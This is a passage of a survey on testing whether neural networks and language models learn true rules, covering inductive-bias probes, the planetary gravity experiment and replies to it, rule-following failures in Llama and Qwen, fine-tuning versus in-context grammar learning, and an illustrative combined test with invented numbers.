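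The prediction was weaker for English questions. Of the 79 models, 59 had a head in the first three layers that usually gave the main-clause auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention. About 76% of those 59 preferred the main-clause rule on new sentences, but the published figures imply that about 67% of all the models did, so finding the head improves the prediction only modestly. This is probably because the main-clause auxiliary always comes first in the training sentences, so a head that merely finds the first auxiliary would pass the same test.

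A head that predicts a rule also does not necessarily help to carry it out. The researchers made every head in each bracket classifier attend equally to all earlier positions. Classifiers with heads that consistently favoured violations then rejected fewer test strings, as expected. But those with heads whose preference depended on how the string ended rejected more, so these heads had been counteracting the rule they predicted. In the question models, doing the same to the relevant heads changed almost nothing.

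On bracket strings like those used in training, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Researchers who test an intervention only on familiar inputs could therefore miss a mechanism that matters a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

### Learning something new as a test of the old

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a model's structural knowledge in how it learns new tasks. Their method, which they call an inductive-bias probe, fine-tunes the model on many small invented datasets and checks what the model predicts for cases those datasets leave out. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it does not read activations.

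In one of their tests, a model had learned to predict the moves of a marker along a line of five positions. The marker starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay, so "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The probe works like this:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a few sequences of moves, each labelled according to where it ends.
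3. Have the copy label other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the answers across all the runs.

A model that has learned to track the position should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, whatever the labels happen to be. It should also tend to separate sequences that end in different places. Vafa and colleagues measure both:

respecting the state = P(same answer | same position)

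distinguishing the state = 1 − P(same answer | different positions)

A model that answered 0 every time would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. A reported score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

All the models trained on the five-position line proposed only legal moves. Yet the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting the position and 0.68 for distinguishing positions, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Learning to propose legal moves in the board game Othello did not make a transformer any more likely to rely on the board position. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures, and the same network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

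Vafa and colleagues also found that the models tended to use the set of legal moves instead. The models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got some pieces wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. Knowing that set is enough to predict a legal next move, much as knowing letter pairs is enough to sort most strings from a simple grammar.

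### Planets without gravity

Their best-known result concerns planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Force follows directly from quantities that determine the orbit, so a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have easily learned to predict it, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers ran its predictions for five samples of solar systems through a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different law for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not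 contain the distance.

Such a program returns a formula even when the numbers are mostly error. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned model had no single law of gravity, but much weaker evidence that it had five different laws.

#### Did fine-tuning erase the law?

Two groups replied in February 2026. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning alters the very thing it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment and compared several ways of getting the force out of the model, on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of its training:

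| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the model's activations, weights unchanged | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

They attribute the damage to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data included many different masses. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most carried less information about the planet's speed and distance.

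A good result after fine-tuning does not establish prior knowledge either. The networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, and probes for energy on the unchanged networks reached correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning reached 0.71, presumably because it taught the network something new.

This is a serious objection to reading the orbital result as proof that the model contained nothing like gravity. But the 0.91 comes from reading activations, which leaves open whether the model used the force to predict orbits. A network that tracks distance for any reason will carry information closely related to 1/r². Vafa and colleagues asked instead whether the model would build on Newtonian quantities when learning a new task. Their negative result stands for the fine-tuning they tried, though broader data might change it.

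Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and neighbouring positions had unrelated representations at the start of training. The model learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could see. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which works out the next step from the current motion. With a longer history, a model can instead use Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to the orbit and continuing along it. Linear probes recovered the quantities that each method needs with these R² values:

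| Positions visible | Force (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately over many steps, but the force was harder to read from them, so the more accurate models were not more Newtonian. An R² of 0.9 is still high, though, so each kind of model also carried a good deal of information about the other method's quantities. Researchers would need to intervene on the force and on the ellipse to find out which one the predictions depend on.

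### Knowing the rule and misapplying it

The planetary model made excellent predictions without any clear sign of the law behind them. The opposite failure is a model that has the rule in front of it and still gets cases wrong. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, give an example. They took their starting point from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. That person's past sums fit ordinary addition, but they fit "quus" just as well:

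x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Those past sums don't settle whether 68 plus 57 should be 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on any finite benchmark cannot establish that a model has learned a rule. This is logically correct, but no test could meet that standard. As with Quine's problem about grammars, new cases and evidence from inside the network can still narrow down the rival rules.

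Their experiments are more useful here than the sceptical argument. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one condition, they told it to assume the answer was yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The model had a correct statement of the rule in its prompt, so an inability to articulate the rule cannot explain the errors.

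Addition gave more detailed results. The prompt told the model to add the last digits and any carry, record the new digit, remove the last digits, and repeat. Llama got 82% of five-digit sums right but none of the 35-digit ones. Some decline is to be expected from a rule-follower that occasionally slips. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is:

accuracy = pⁿ

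An accuracy of 82% over five steps implies a p of about 0.96. At that rate, roughly 25% of the sums would be correct over 35 steps. Llama did worse, but p may fall as the numbers get longer, because the model has more digits to copy at each step. The collapse therefore does not prove that Llama switched to another rule.

Correct answers were also unreliable evidence that the model had followed the procedure. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of them. For 55900 + 40560, it recorded a zero at every step, and its final step implied an answer of 100000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its written steps, so it must have been getting most of its answers some other way.

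Barman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, and Qwen with its separate reasoning mode turned off. Newer models that reason at length may follow the same procedures much further. Comparing the answer with the written steps would still be worthwhile, because it revealed an error that accuracy alone would not have shown.

### Fine-tuning and prompts compared

Barman's models were given the rule. When a model has to infer a rule from examples, the way it receives them may affect what it learns. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters strings from artificial grammars, either as training data or in the prompt, with no instructions. They tested whether a model gave higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical strings one edit away.

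Every model passed with an AUC above 0.99 after enough fine-tuning, typically on about 512 strings. Results varied much more when models learned from the prompt, where the average AUC with up to 32 strings ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across model families. With the same number of strings, most models did better with fine-tuning, though a few did nearly as well from the prompt alone. Learning from the prompt also depended more on the symbols, and the same grammar became harder when its strings used tokens that had rarely appeared in the model's original training.

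Ghosh and colleagues also measured whether learning in the prompt and fine-tuning made the same strings easy or hard for a model to predict. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the models saw more examples and got better at the language. A rule recovered from a model that learned in the prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the rule its fine-tuned copy follows, even if both judge most strings correctly.

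The researchers also tested both versions on related languages, made by changing one to five rules of the grammar. The two versions did about equally well, and succeeded only on the closest language. This is weak evidence of which version had learned the original rules better, because we would not expect a model that has learned one grammar exactly to favour strings from another.

The main test has a weakness familiar from experiments with people, because a model can detect some edits without knowing the larger structure. In the grammar that Ghosh and colleagues print, an 8 is always followed by a 7, so a model that knows only this can detect any edit that separates the two.

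### An illustration of a combined test

Verdicts, probes, interventions and stated rules each leave questions open that another could help answer. The cat task illustrates how they might be used together on one model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on strings that either contain both a digit and the word "cat", labelled True, or contain neither, labelled False. The rules "contains a digit" and "contains 'cat'" both fit every training string. The test uses 100 new strings on which the two rules disagree, 50 with a digit but no "cat" and 50 with "cat" but no digit. The researchers take four measurements to find out whether the model uses the digit rule.

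1. They count how many verdicts follow the digit rule. A model that guessed would reach 60 or more only about 3% of the time.
2. They use a probe to read the verdict from a late layer. The probe must detect "this string counts as True" and not "there is a digit", which is readable in almost any network. They could train it on other sorting tasks that the model has learned, such as finding strings with a colour word.
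3. They intervene on the rule. Using unrelated text, they find the activations in an earlier layer that carry the presence of a digit. They remove that information from the 50 strings with a digit and add it to the other 50, then count how many verdicts and probe readings change.
4. They ask for the rule, in several wordings and with no examples in view.

| Result on the 100 test strings | Rule user | Memoriser | Knows the rule but misapplies it |
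|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that follow the digit rule | 96 | 52 | 57 |
| Probe readings that follow the digit rule | 97 | 54 | 93 |
| Verdicts changed by the intervention | 92 | 9 | 13 |
| Probe readings changed by the intervention | 94 | 11 | 90 |
| Stated rule | Right or wrong | Usually wrong | "Contains a digit" |

The rule user may be unable to state its rule. If so, the first four rows distinguish it from a model that has no rule. The memoriser labels new strings by their resemblance to particular training strings, so an intervention on the digit affects only a few of its verdicts. In the last column, the digit rule produces the right verdict inside the network, but something later, such as a strong tendency to output True, overrides it.

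A score near 50 can mean several things. A model using the rule "contains 'cat' and a digit" would answer False to all 100 strings, and one using "contains 'cat' or a digit" would answer True to all of them. Both would match the digit rule 50 times. The researchers should therefore look at the two groups of strings separately before calling a model a memoriser. They could also reword the prompts and see whether the same errors return, as Dienes and Scott did with people.

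A model could misapply the rule earlier than the table assumes. If it loses track partway through a long string, it never reaches the right internal verdict, so its probe readings would be poor too. To distinguish it from a model that has memorised cases, the researchers would have to show that it reliably applies the rule to short strings it has never seen.

#### How much of this researchers have done

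Li and colleagues tested rival rules and intervened on attention, but their networks are too small and specialised to describe anything. Wessel copied activations and so changed which pattern a model completed, though only for patterns given in the prompt. ArticulateRules compared models' labels on altered strings with their stated rules, but did not look inside the models. Barman and colleagues compared answers with written steps. None of these studies took all four measurements on the same model.

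#### What could still go wrong

The first difficulty for the combined test is that the activations that carry "there is a digit" may also carry related information, such as that the string looks like a code or a price. If the model uses that information, the intervention will change its verdicts even if the model does not follow the digit rule. A second copy of the model, trained on extra strings whose labels fit "contains 'cat'" but not the digit rule, could serve as a control. Changing the digit information in that copy should not change its verdicts.

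Circuits can also overlap. Wessel found that one set of heads could carry out either of two patterns, so switching off a component might disable both candidate rules without showing which one the model was using. A backup mechanism can instead compensate for the lost component, which may be why the bracket classifiers kept almost all their accuracy on familiar strings. Swapping one rule's activations for the other's is more informative than removing either, because the two rules then predict different verdicts.

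The stated rule is harder to test because the regularity a model follows may not fit into a short sentence. An accurate description of the 18 single-layer bracket classifiers would need one clause for familiar strings and another for unfamiliar ones, and would have to say where the boundary lies. Other classifiers accepted some test strings and rejected others without matching any rule the researchers had named. A judge who marks answers against a list of tidy rules will fail all of these models. A better test is to give the model's description to someone who has not seen its verdicts and count how many of the 100 verdicts they predict correctly.
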